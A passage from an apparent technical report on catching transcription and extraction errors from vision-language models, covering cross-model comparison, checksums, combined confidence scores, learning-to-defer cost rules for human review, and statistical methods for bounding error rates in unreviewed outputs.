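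The researchers tested this on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had graded for accuracy. They compared it with showing a model the page and its transcription and asking for a grade. With GPT-4o as the second model in both methods, comparing readings scored 48.0 on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a method finds with how often it is right, and asking for a grade scored 40.0. The advantage came from flawed transcriptions. Comparing readings scored 65 against 48 on the worst group, but 57 against 72 on the nearly perfect group. It therefore seems better at finding bad pages and worse at recognizing good ones, which would send more good pages to a reviewer.

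Humphries tested the idea on handwriting in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. He compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of his 18th- and 19th-century English documents with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and flagged the text wherever either of them differed from Gemini 3 Pro's. He had previously used a second model to correct the first one's text, but the newest models introduced about as many errors as they removed. Now a person looks at the page and decides on the reading.

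Leaving aside capitals and punctuation, the first transcription had 139 errors in 10,060 words. The comparison produced 374 flags and found 106 of the errors, or 76%. Counting each flag as one word gives this breakdown:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 106 | 268 | 374 |
| Not flagged | 33 | 9,653 | 9,686 |
| Total | 139 | 9,921 | 10,060 |

Only 28% of the flags (106 of 374) marked real errors. Checking them is still an efficient use of a reviewer's time, because they covered about 4% of the text, and the same number of words chosen at random would have contained about five errors. If the reviewer settled every flag correctly, 0.33% of the words would still be wrong.

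Humphries has a stake in the result because he builds ArchivePearl, a transcription tool that uses this method. He also tested it on a single English collection. A reader who works with Polish handwriting replied that no other company's model came close to Gemini on it, which left only two Gemini models to compare. Humphries chose models from different families because models from one company may share more of their mistakes, but he doesn't say how many of the 106 errors the comparison with Claude revealed and how many only the comparison with the second Gemini model revealed.

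A traditional recogniser would provide a more independent second reading. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, such recognisers copied misspelled print much more faithfully than general vision-language models did, so they might expose some of the "Moose" errors that several vision-language models share. But using one would also produce many more flags. Humphries puts the word error rate of the best specialised programs at around 20% on documents they haven't been trained for. Comparing the output of one of these programs with an accurate transcription would flag roughly 2,000 words in 10,000, over five times as many as his method did.

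### Image quality

Software can measure the quality of an image before any model reads it. A common test for blur compares the brightness of each pixel with that of its neighbours. Sharp edges produce large differences, so a low variance in these differences (the Laplacian variance) suggests that the image is blurred. Software can also measure contrast, the amount of ink and the height of the letters. Measuring each field separately makes sense because one smudged field hardly changes the average for a page.

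Small letters are a sign that a reading may be wrong, but letter height alone isn't a reliable guide. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) asked volunteers to film packaging, books and other objects while walking backwards, so that the same text became steadily smaller and less clear. The models' accuracy began to fall when the text was about 20 pixels high, but on clean computer-generated text most of them stayed accurate down to about 5 pixels. A height limit suited to phone pictures would therefore flag many readable scans.

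Sharpness has a similar weakness with handwriting, since a sharp scan of a doctor's scrawl may still be illegible. Image quality also doesn't show when a model has replaced a clearly written word with a more probable one, as the models did with sharp printed pages in Lee and colleagues' test.

### Checksums and totals

Some fields must follow a rule. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits. To test it, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Changing a single digit always changes the remainder, so the test catches every account number with exactly one misread digit. If several digits are wrong, about one number in 97 will pass by chance.

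Totals provide a weaker check. If an invoice shows a net amount of 250, tax of 50 and a total of 300, reading the total as 3,000 breaks the sum, although the check doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. If the software reads 250 as 280 and 300 as 330, the sum still works and the check misses both errors. A vision-language model could make such a pair of errors by inferring one number from the others, as the models in Choi and colleagues' test sometimes did with the two amounts on a cheque. The OCBC prompt included the rule that the total equals the net amount plus tax, which might encourage this. A correct reading can also fail the check if the person who wrote the invoice added it up wrongly.

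Most names, dates and ordinary words have no checksum. In the OCBC study, such rules added little to the other signals because the wrong values usually had a valid format and the documents contained no numbers with check digits.

### Combining the signals

Since these signals miss different errors, a system can combine them. Jin and colleagues calculated 34 measurements for each field and trained a classifier made up of many small decision trees to predict whether the extracted value was right. The measurements fall into three groups:

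- Perception (11 measurements) covers the model's stated confidence, the quality of the image around the value, easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and the difference between the model's reading and a traditional recogniser's.
- Layout (15) covers whether the value appears on the page at all, and whether it sits where that field appeared in similar past documents.
- Validation (8) covers formats, plausible ranges, checksums and totals, and whether a second vision-language model gives the same value.

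The researchers tested the combined score on real invoices (the DocILE dataset), artificial invoices (FATURA) and forms for buying advertising (VRDU), using Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They reported an AUROC of 0.90–0.99 for the combined score, compared with 0.54–0.74 for the models' own signals, which were stated confidence and agreement among repeated runs. They also measured how many fields the system could accept without review while keeping errors among the accepted fields to 10% or less. With both models, the combined score allowed it to accept 49–72% of the fields, compared with 0.1–7% for stated confidence and at most 0.4% for agreement among repeated runs.

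| | AUROC, models' own signals | AUROC, combined score | Accepted at 10% error, own signals | Accepted at 10% error, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.66–0.74 | 0.915 | 0–1.6% | 49.4% |
| Artificial invoices | 0.54–0.61 | 0.997 | 0.1–7.0% | 72.3% |
| Advertising forms | 0.55–0.63 | 0.928 | 0.1–2.9% | 70.8% |

The first row shows why AUROC alone isn't enough to judge a score. A value of 0.74 suggests a moderately useful score, but so many wrong fields had top scores that almost no fields could be accepted safely.

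Only 52% to 64% of the extracted values were right, which also limits the share that can be accepted. If 52% are right, even a score that perfectly separated right readings from wrong ones would let the system accept at most about 57% of the fields at a 10% error rate (0.517 ÷ 0.9), and that error rate is far too high for payments. With a target of 5%, the system could use the combined score to accept 28% of the fields from the real invoices, 68% from the artificial invoices and 41% from the advertising forms.

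The true error rate among accepted dates may be higher than reported, because the matching rule that Jin and colleagues describe counts two dates as the same if they share at least two of their numbers. Under that rule, 3 April 2020 would match 3 May 2020.

The study tested business documents, not handwriting specifically, and some of its signals are especially suited to those documents. Layout accounted for about half of the classifier's decisions. Layout helps when a model picks the wrong item, such as the sender's name instead of the recipient's, and it could work for census forms or cheques. It won't help with a personal letter, where a name can appear anywhere, or with an amount that the model finds in the right place but misreads.

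Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, reached a similar result with GPT-4o on 267 test fields from the same collection of real invoices. His 40 signals include the model's answers to two differently worded requests. Asking for each field in turn tends to make the model invent values for missing fields, while asking what the document contains tends to make it overlook inconspicuous ones, so comparing the two answers can expose both kinds of mistake. The full score had an AUROC of 0.928, against 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.744 for five repeated runs. Only about 71 of the 267 fields were wrong, so small differences between versions of his score may be due to chance.

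Kumar got an AUROC of 0.896 using only signals from a traditional recogniser, slightly higher than the 0.880 from token probabilities. He concludes that most extraction errors start with the document and not the model. That is plausible for badly scanned invoices, but it fits less well with prior-driven errors, which models also make on clear text.

Kumar and Yao and colleagues agree that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide. Kumar adds evidence from outside the model, which requires a second request and a separate recogniser. Yao and colleagues' method needs only one run but requires access to the model's hidden states. Their main results aren't comparable, because Kumar reports an AUROC and Yao and colleagues report a share of correct decisions. Kumar's score transferred better to new material, with an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining. But receipts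 resemble invoices much more than Yao and colleagues' datasets resemble one another, and neither study tested its method on a collection of handwriting.

### Errors that no signal flags

A clearly written "Mooss" that every model reads as "Moose" can pass all of these checks. "Moose" is a common word, so its token probability is likely to be high. Repeated runs can give the same answer, the image is sharp, and an ordinary word has no checksum. Combining the checks into one score does little to catch this error, because none of them detects it.

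Omissions are also hard to catch. Token probabilities and stated confidence describe the text a model wrote, so a line it skipped has no score. Another model's transcription will reveal the gap only if it includes the missing text. Of the 33 errors that escaped Humphries's comparison, five were small deletions that all three models made.

To find all 33 errors, someone would have to compare the 9,686 unflagged words with the original pages, and would come across about one error per 290 words.

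## When a check by a person is worth its cost

A person should check a reading when the errors that checking prevents would cost more than the reviewer's time and the errors the reviewer adds. With plausible figures for an office, this means checking every field that has more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. Checking every field would cost more and could leave more errors, because reviewers sometimes change correct readings.

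### The break-even point

The rule needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the reading is wrong. If the confidence score is calibrated, p is 1 minus the score.
- L is the loss from an error that gets through.
- r is the cost of one review.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong readings sent for review that the reviewer corrects.
- s is the spoil rate, the share of right readings sent for review that the reviewer makes wrong.

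A review saves L if the reading is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, which has a probability of p × c. It loses L if the reading is right and the reviewer spoils it, which has a probability of (1 − p) × s. The review costs r either way, so it is worthwhile when:

p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × s × L

Collecting the terms in p and dividing by L gives the limit above which a person should look:

p > (r ÷ L + s) ÷ (c + s)

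Suppose a review costs $0.20, or 30 seconds of a clerk's time at $24 an hour. An error costs $50, and the clerk corrects 90% of wrong readings and spoils 0.5% of right ones. A review is then worth its cost when the chance of error is above (0.004 + 0.005) ÷ 0.905, or about 1%, which puts the confidence threshold at 99%. The table shows the effect of changing one of these figures.

| Change | Limit on p |
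|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| An error costs $5 instead of $50 | 5.0% |
| The clerk catches 50% of errors instead of 90% | 1.8% |
| The clerk spoils 2% of right readings instead of 0.5% | 2.6% |
| The clerk never spoils a right reading | 0.4% |

A less careful clerk should check fewer fields, since each check prevents less harm and causes more. Even if reviews were free, a field would be worth checking only if its chance of being wrong were above s ÷ (c + s), which is 0.55% here.

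The formula assumes that the clerk catches the same share of errors in every kind of field, but the clerk is more likely to miss prior-driven errors. An office should therefore measure its own catch rate, preferably on the kinds of error its machine makes.

### A batch of 10,000 fields

Suppose a machine reads 10,000 fields and sorts them into three groups by confidence score. The confident group has 8,000 fields, of which 0.2% are wrong. The doubtful group has 1,500, with 3% wrong, and the very doubtful group has 500, with 30% wrong. The last column gives the average saving from reviewing one field, before subtracting the clerk's pay.

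| Group | Errors without review | Errors after review | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16 | 41.5 | −$0.16 |
| Doubtful | 45 | 11.8 | $1.11 |
| Very doubtful | 150 | 16.8 | $13.33 |

Reviewing the confident group makes it worse. The clerk would correct about 14 of its 16 errors but spoil about 40 of its 7,984 right readings. The office would lose 16 cents on each review even if the clerk worked for nothing. The totals for the whole batch are:

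| Policy | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 211 | $10,550 | $0 | $10,550 |
| Review the two doubtful groups | 45 | $2,226 | $400 | $2,626 |
| Review everything | 70 | $3,502 | $2,000 | $5,502 |

How much worse it is to review everything depends on the spoil rate.

| Spoil rate | Errors left (total cost), two doubtful groups | Errors left (total cost), everything |
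|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 ($2,175) | 21 ($3,055) |
| 0.1% | 37 ($2,265) | 31 ($3,544) |
| 0.5% | 45 ($2,626) | 70 ($5,502) |
| 2% | 72 ($3,980) | 217 ($12,844) |

Reviewing everything leaves fewer errors than selective review only if the clerk spoils less than 0.18% of correct readings, or about one in 550. If the clerk spoils more than 1.9%, reviewing everything leaves more errors than reviewing nothing. But it costs more than selective review at every spoil rate in the table. Even if the clerk never spoiled a reading, checking the confident group would take $1,600 of working time to prevent $720 of losses, so it would save money only if each review cost less than 9 cents.

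These results also depend on how accurate the machine's confidence scores are. If the machine were overconfident and 2% of the "confident" fields were wrong, those fields would contain 160 errors, and reviewing them would save about 66 cents per field for 20 cents of work.

### Chow's rule

The idea of weighing errors against refusals to answer comes from early work on character recognition. Chow (1957) treated reading a character as a statistical decision and assigned weights to the various errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting characters and relates the share a machine rejects to the share it gets wrong.

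*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) restates the rule for a machine with a fixed cost per rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.004, the machine should answer only when it is at least 99.6% confident. The formula above gives the same result if the reviewer catches every error and introduces none, because the limit then becomes r ÷ L.

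Chow also showed that an office can calculate the error rate from the rejections alone. Suppose the office lowers its limit on p from 2% to 1%, and this flags another 300 fields. Each has between a 1% and a 2% chance of being wrong, so they should contain three to six errors. The office can calculate this without knowing the correct text, but only if its probabilities are accurate.

### Asking whoever is likelier to be right

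Chow's rule ignores how well the person will do. Suppose a reviewer types the whole field from the image, as the census operators did, and gets it wrong with probability e, whatever the machine read. The catch rate is then 1 − e, the spoil rate is e, and the limit becomes:

p > r ÷ L + e

A check by a person is worthwhile when the machine's chance of error exceeds the person's by enough to cover the cost of the review. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this rule, for any measure of loss. If reviews are free and all errors count equally, the rule reduces to a result that Mozannar and Sontag prove, which is that the machine should hand over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right.

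This can reverse the order in which fields go to review. Suppose the machine's confidence is 80% for a doctor's scrawled note, which the clerk would read correctly 75% of the time, and 95% for an amount, which the clerk would read correctly 99% of the time. Review would make the note less accurate, while reviewing the amount would cost 20 cents and prevent an average loss of $2. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would still send the note to review first.

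*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this approach learning to defer and proves that the older approach is a special case in which the person does equally well on every example. It gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanoma without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The paper also assumes that the person may have information the model lacks, as a pharmacist with the patient's earlier prescriptions does.

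In WildHandBench, people beat the machine only on tables and formulas. If the same is true of an office's staff, the office should send them tables and formulas more readily than running text, even when the machine's output is equally uncertain for both.

The person's accuracy can also affect how developers train the machine. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where a person handles the larger group perfectly and the model is too simple to learn both. Training the model on everything produces poor results on both groups, so the model does better to learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. Mozannar and Sontag expect the most benefit when the model or its training data is limited. Soen and colleagues note that retraining large models can be prohibitively expensive, so they keep the model fixed and learn only the rule for handing cases to a person.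 An office that buys its handwriting reader from another company has to do the same.

Either way, someone has to estimate e for different kinds of field, which requires many examples of reviewers' decisions alongside the correct answers. Such examples are expensive to collect. According to Alves, Leitão and colleagues, in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, researchers often test on crude simulations of experts instead. It is also hard to estimate e for clean fields from the census figures, because operators saw mostly messy ones. They got up to 2.2% of their fields wrong, which probably overstates how often they would have misread clean ones.

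### When the rule itself may be wrong

A rule that compares two estimates can fail if either one is wrong. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) account for the rule's uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. Their rule can return "defer", "don't defer" or both. If it returns both, it is unclear whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right, and an office could ask a second person or withhold the reading. They report safer decisions on tasks that include classifying images and hate speech.

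*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, rather than a separately trained deferral model, to decide when to consult a person. The method produces a set of plausible answers from the model's output. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system picks an expert based on the mistakes each one has made before. If a digit could be 1 or 7, for example, it could go to whoever is best at telling them apart. Someone still has to choose how often the set may miss the right answer. That choice affects how many cases go to people, so it should account for the costs of errors and reviews.

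A reading can be doubtful because the writing is ambiguous or because the page is unlike the model's training data. An unfamiliar page is a bigger problem for a cost rule, because the estimate of p may be meaningless. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) describes a system that first measures how closely a case resembles the training data for each possible answer. If the case isn't close enough to the data for any answer, the system sends it straight to the available person with the best average record. Otherwise, the system compares the model's chance of being right with each person's.

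Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) report that this kind of switching beat existing methods at detecting fraud. A census office could use it when a form arrives in a script its machine was not trained on. But people may struggle with unfamiliar pages too, and choosing the reviewer with the best average record helps little if none of the reviewers can read that script.

People can also exploit the rule that decides when a person checks. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, warns that attackers could redirect cases to weaker decision-makers or overload the human experts. For example, someone passing forged cheques might choose a bank whose reviewers are already busy with thousands of smudged cheques.

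Most of this research concerns systems that choose from a fixed list of labels. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues selected 100 papers on rejecting and deferring for their survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, and concentrated on such classifiers. A handwriting recognition system can produce any string of text, so it is harder to list the possible answers or predict how well a reviewer will do on each.

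### When there are too few reviewers

One clerk who takes 30 seconds per field can check 960 fields in an eight-hour day. Of the 10,000 fields in the batch, 2,000 are worth checking, so the office has to choose which of those to check.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that each person or model should get the cases in which its advantage over the other is greatest. Here the clerk should check all 500 very doubtful fields and 460 of the doubtful ones, which leaves about 68 errors. One more review would save $1.11 on average. Economists call this the shadow price of the clerk's time, and overtime is worthwhile if it costs less than this per review.

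In practice, the error rates in such a calculation are uncertain and have to be learned. Wu and colleagues approximate the shadow price with a running tally that rises whenever a person or model gets more than its share of cases, which makes the system less likely to send it the next one. However, their method aims to give each person or model a fixed share of the work. If the office required people to review 30% of fields, the clerk would have to review 1,000 high-confidence fields, which would then contain about three more errors than before.

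*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) treats the reviewers' backlog as part of the cost of a check. Each case sent for review adds the cost of the review itself and of waiting, including the delay to later cases. The system should send a case to a person only if the expected loss from accepting the machine's answer exceeds this total, so the limit on p depends on the length of the queue.

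Suppose each minute of delay costs 2 cents per field. A field that joins an empty queue is finished after 30 seconds, which adds 1 cent to the 20-cent review and leaves the limit at about 1%. A field with 99 others ahead of it is finished after 50 minutes, which brings the cost of its review to $1.20 and raises the limit to 3.2%, before counting the delay to later fields. In tests on medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues found that taking the queue into account greatly reduced costs when the experts couldn't keep up, but made no difference when they could finish each question before the next arrived.

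The same study deals with a less obvious problem: the system learns whether an answer was right only if a person checks it. If the first few dates with a score of 97% happen to be right, the system may decide that such dates are always right and stop sending them. It would then never see the errors that would correct this belief. To avoid this, the researchers' algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the evidence. If a person has checked N answers with the same confidence level and found no errors, and the system expects to handle T cases in all, it assumes:

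accuracy = e^(−(ln T + ln ln T) ÷ N)

In a batch of 10,000 fields, 100 checks that find no errors justify assuming an accuracy of only 89%, and 1,000 justify assuming 98.9%. The study assumes that experts are always right, so with an empty queue and the costs used here, the system would need an assumed accuracy of 99.6% to accept a field without a check. Reaching that would take about 2,850 error-free checks at one confidence level, which is too many for a batch of this size. Such a cautious estimate makes more sense for an office that handles millions of fields or whose errors cost little.

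Reviewers make mistakes, and they may make more as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual load of 50. The paper's system tracks how many cases a person has handled and sets upper and lower limits on the total. One example reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%.

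In tests on image classification, this system was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue when people handled the same share of cases. But the reviewers were simulated, and their accuracy followed the kind of curve the system was designed for, so the size of the benefit for real staff is unknown. The cost rule still shows why fatigue matters. If a tired clerk's catch rate falls from 90% to 50% and the spoil rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the lowest p that justifies a check rises from 1% to 4.6%. The 1,500 doubtful fields, which have a 3% chance of error, would no longer be worth sending to that clerk.

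### Separate thresholds for different fields

Using one threshold for a whole form makes sense only if every error on it costs about the same. The table keeps the same clerk as before and varies only the loss from an error.

| Loss from an error | Limit on p | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| $5 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| $50 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| $500 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

A misspelled street name that the postman can work out may belong in the first row, and an error in a bank account number may belong in the last. If an error costs less than about 22 cents, review is not worthwhile even when the output is certain to be wrong, because the clerk's time costs more than the correction saves.

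The loss can also differ between two equally uncertain readings of the same field. In the earlier cheque example, the machine read 3,000 with a confidence of 57%, and gave 300 a probability of 38% and 8,000 a probability of 5%. Multiplying each alternative's probability by the size of the mistake, $2,700 or $5,000, and adding the results gives an average error of about $1,280. If the alternatives were 3,001 and 3,002 with the same probabilities, the reading would be just as uncertain, but the average error would be less than $1.

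Another reason for separate thresholds is that a machine's scores may be more reliable for some kinds of output than others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best choice when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. For example, if dates with a score of 99% are right only 97% of the time but amounts with that score are right 99.9% of the time, the office should require a higher score for dates than for amounts. Recalibrating the scores for each type of field would also solve this, if the office has enough checked examples of each.

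A low threshold for small sums is defensible only if L includes everyone's losses. Citizens Bank ignored discrepancies below $50, but its customers bore much of the cost. The bank also knew that something was wrong each time, so p was close to 1. If a reviewer resolves 90% of discrepancies, checking one of $49 is worthwhile unless the check costs more than about $44. Some US courts similarly compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm to decide whether someone was negligent.

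### Losses without a price

A clinic may be unwilling to put a price on a patient's injury. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) discusses two ways to set a rule for review without one. The clinic can set the highest selective risk (the error rate among readings accepted without review) it will tolerate, then maximize coverage (the share of readings accepted without review). Or it can set a minimum coverage based on how many readings its staff can review, then minimize the selective risk.

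If the clinic accepts only the confident group in the batch of 10,000, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 0.2%. If it tolerates a selective risk of 0.5%, it can also accept 960 of the doubtful fields, which raises coverage to almost 90%.

This avoids naming a price, but the choice still implies one. Rearranging the cost rule gives the loss at which a review just breaks even:

L = r ÷ [p × (c + s) − s]

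For a field with a 3% chance of error, a check is worth its cost if an error would do more than about $9 of harm. A clinic that accepts such readings while it has a clerk free to check them is acting as if a wrong dose did no more than about $9 of harm. This calculation is a useful test of a target that someone chose because it sounded strict.

### Outputs to check at any confidence

The harm an error would do, however great, isn't enough on its own to justify having a person check every output, including those the machine is confident about. As the loss L grows, the limit on p falls only to 0.55%, because an error the clerk introduces does as much harm as one the machine made. If the machine's chance of misreading a dose is really 0.1%, sending such readings to this clerk will cause more wrong doses than it prevents, so the check isn't worthwhile even if each wrong dose costs a million dollars.

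The organisation therefore has to lower the spoil rate. One way is to accept a correction only if a second person, working separately, makes the same change. If their mistakes are independent, the catch rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, but the spoil rate falls to at most 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. The average cost hardly rises, because the second person sees only the fields that the first wants to change. With a loss of $5,000, the limit on p is then about 0.008%, so nearly every reading is worth checking. But two people may misread an ambiguous stroke in the same way, so the real spoil rate will be higher. For a prescription, calling the doctor may be safer than asking a second reader.

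Such outputs are also worth checking because very high scores are hard to verify. To tell whether readings scored 99.99% are wrong only once in 10,000, an office would need to check tens of thousands of them. Errors that occur because a model favors likely text over what is written may also score this highly, even when the writing is clear.

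## How to limit errors in the outputs nobody checks

An office can limit errors in unchecked outputs by using a sample of fields with known answers to set the threshold for accepting an output without review, then auditing accepted outputs at random. The usual way of setting the threshold keeps the error rate under the limit only on average, and only while new documents resemble the sample. A stricter method keeps the error rate under the limit with a stated probability, but it needs more checked fields and accepts fewer outputs.

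### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk both depend on the threshold, t. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, defines them as probabilities, which an office can estimate from a sample:

coverage(t) = readings with a score of at least t ÷ all readings

selective risk(t) = wrong readings with a score of at least t ÷ all readings with a score of at least t

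The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. In the earlier batch of 10,000 fields, accepting the doubtful group as well as the confident one raises coverage from 80% to 95% and selective risk from 0.2% to 0.64%. Accepting everything raises coverage to 100% and selective risk to 2.11%. If the scores were random, selective risk would be about 2.11% at every level of coverage, so the further the curve falls below 2.11%, the more useful the scores are.

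Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but it can increase selective risk, the share of accepted readings that are wrong. Suppose a machine accepts four readings, and the only wrong one, "Moose" for the handwritten "Mooss", has the highest score. Selective risk is 25%. As the threshold rises and the machine rejects the three correct readings one by one, selective risk climbs to 33%, 50% and then 100%. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor way to prevent errors that score higher than most correct readings.

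### The add-one rule

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, describes the usual way to set a threshold:

1. Draw a random sample of fields from the office's own work and have people establish the right text for each.
2. Run the machine on the sample, and record each score and whether the reading was right.
3. For each possible threshold, count the fields it would accept and the errors among them.
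4. Choose the lowest threshold that meets the condition below. If none does, review everything.

(1 + errors) ÷ (1 + accepted fields) ≤ limit

The extra error keeps a threshold from qualifying on the basis of too few fields. If a threshold accepts ten fields from the sample and all of them are right, its observed error rate is zero, but the rule counts it as 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. With a limit of 1%, a threshold with no observed errors must accept at least 99 fields to qualify.

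The rule limits the error rate only on average. If 100 offices each drew a sample and set a threshold this way, their average error rate should be no more than about 1%, but many of the offices could have a higher rate.

Even the average is only approximate, because the standard proof assumes that a stricter threshold never makes the loss worse. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration* explains that selective risk violates this assumption, since a stricter threshold can reject correct answers as well as wrong ones, and rejecting a correct answer raises the risk.

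For that reason, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) settles for a guarantee that becomes exact only as the sample grows large. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, works out how far the average can exceed the limit in a finite sample. For a rule without the extra error, and a limit below 50%, he proves that:

average selective risk ≤ limit + 2 × (1 − limit) × K ÷ (n + 1)

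Here n is the number of fields in the sample, and K measures how unstable the threshold is. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one field is left out, averaged over possible samples. With a limit of 1%, 1,000 fields and a K of 3, the average could be as high as 1.6%. In a test on 1,000 photographs with a limit of 10%, Angelopoulos estimated the excess at 0.6 percentage points, and the accuracy of the accepted labels was just under 90%. An excess that hardly matters with a limit of 10% would matter a great deal with a limit of 1%.

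### A limit with a stated probability

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a stronger guarantee. For each possible threshold, they assume that the true selective risk is above the limit and ask how easily luck could explain the result in the sample. If the threshold accepts n fields with k errors, they calculate:

p = probability of k or fewer errors among n fields, if each is wrong with a probability equal to the limit

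A threshold passes if p is at most 5%, or whatever risk of failure the office has chosen. Each extra test is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck, so the office tests them in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stops at the first failure. It then uses the lowest threshold that passed. With the 5% cutoff, the probability that the true selective risk at that threshold is within the limit is at least 95%.

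The table shows how many errors each method allows in the sample when the limit is 1%.

| Fields accepted in the sample | Errors allowed, add-one rule | Errors allowed, Learn-then-Test at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Cannot pass |
| 300 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 29 | 20 |

Under Learn-then-Test, a threshold can pass only if it accepts at least 299 fields, even when none of them contain errors. An office that starts with a threshold so strict that it accepts only 50 fields will fail the first test and have to stop, so it should start with one that accepts several hundred. Jin and colleagues used this method to set the 10% limit in their study of business documents.

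### What happened on 800 receipts

Gurram, who works at Zasti AI, tested both kinds of guarantee on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were right. The model worked from text that other software had extracted, not from images, so the study doesn't test how well these methods control errors in reading handwriting.

He randomly split the receipts in half, set the threshold on one half and measured the error rate on the other. He repeated this 40 times with a limit of 10% and found three ways the usual procedure fails.

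Errors cluster within documents. A faded receipt can cause errors in several fields at once, so 20 fields from one receipt provide less evidence than 20 fields from different receipts. Gurram estimated that clustering roughly halved his effective sample size. On an earlier set of 6,901 fields, the add-one rule produced an average error rate of 10.5% and exceeded the limit in half of the trials. Handwritten forms probably have the same problem, because a person whose sevens look like ones may cause errors in numbers throughout the page.

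Another failure comes from using the same fields to train the confidence score and to set the threshold. The score looks better on those fields than it will on new ones, so the threshold ends up too low. With a flexible score made of many small decision trees, this mistake produced a coverage of 41.6%, but the error rate was 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of trials. Training the score on one set of receipts and setting the threshold on another reduced coverage to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%. The mistake barely affected a simple score with five inputs, so it is easy to overlook until someone adopts a more complex score.

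Tied scores cause a different kind of failure, because a threshold has to accept or reject all fields with the same score together. A software fault left one of Gurram's signals at zero for every field, which reduced the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. The smallest group that a threshold could then accept contained 245 fields and had an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold could pass. When he deliberately zeroed the same signal in the intact data, the coverage that Learn-then-Test allowed fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. Stated confidence is prone to ties because models tend to repeat a few round numbers; Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values.

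After restoring the missing signal, Gurram compared several guarantees on the full set. Only the first row uses separate receipts to train the score and set the threshold, and only the last two rows account for clustering. The Learn-then-Test rows use a 90% confidence level.

| Guarantee | Coverage | Average error rate | Trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only (add-one rule) | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
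| Learn-then-Test, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| Learn-then-Test, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
| Learn-then-Test, treating receipts as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

The method in the first row met its limit on average but exceeded it in nearly half of the trials, so a single office using it could well exceed the limit. Only the method in the last row makes assumptions that match the way documents arrive, and it accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 trials. It also limits the average error rate per receipt instead of the rate across all fields. When Gurram trained the score and set the threshold on separate receipts for this method too, coverage fell to 0.6%.

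The drop from 31.8% to 6.0% isn't due only to the stronger guarantee, because the first row uses the more flexible score and the others use the simple one. Results also depended on the model. With the add-one rule, Gurram could accept 16.7% of the fields from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.9% from the open model Qwen2.5-14B, but almost none from either under the stricter guarantees.

The true error rates may be lower than these figures. Three people rechecked 149 accepted fields and found two wrong, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 4.8%. Gurram attributes the difference to overly harsh automatic marking, since 21% of the receipt fields it had marked wrong were right. That alone would reduce an error rate of 9.6% to about 7.6%. But the faulty marks may have been concentrated among the high-scoring fields, where a supposed error is more likely to be a marking mistake.

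### Random audits of accepted outputs

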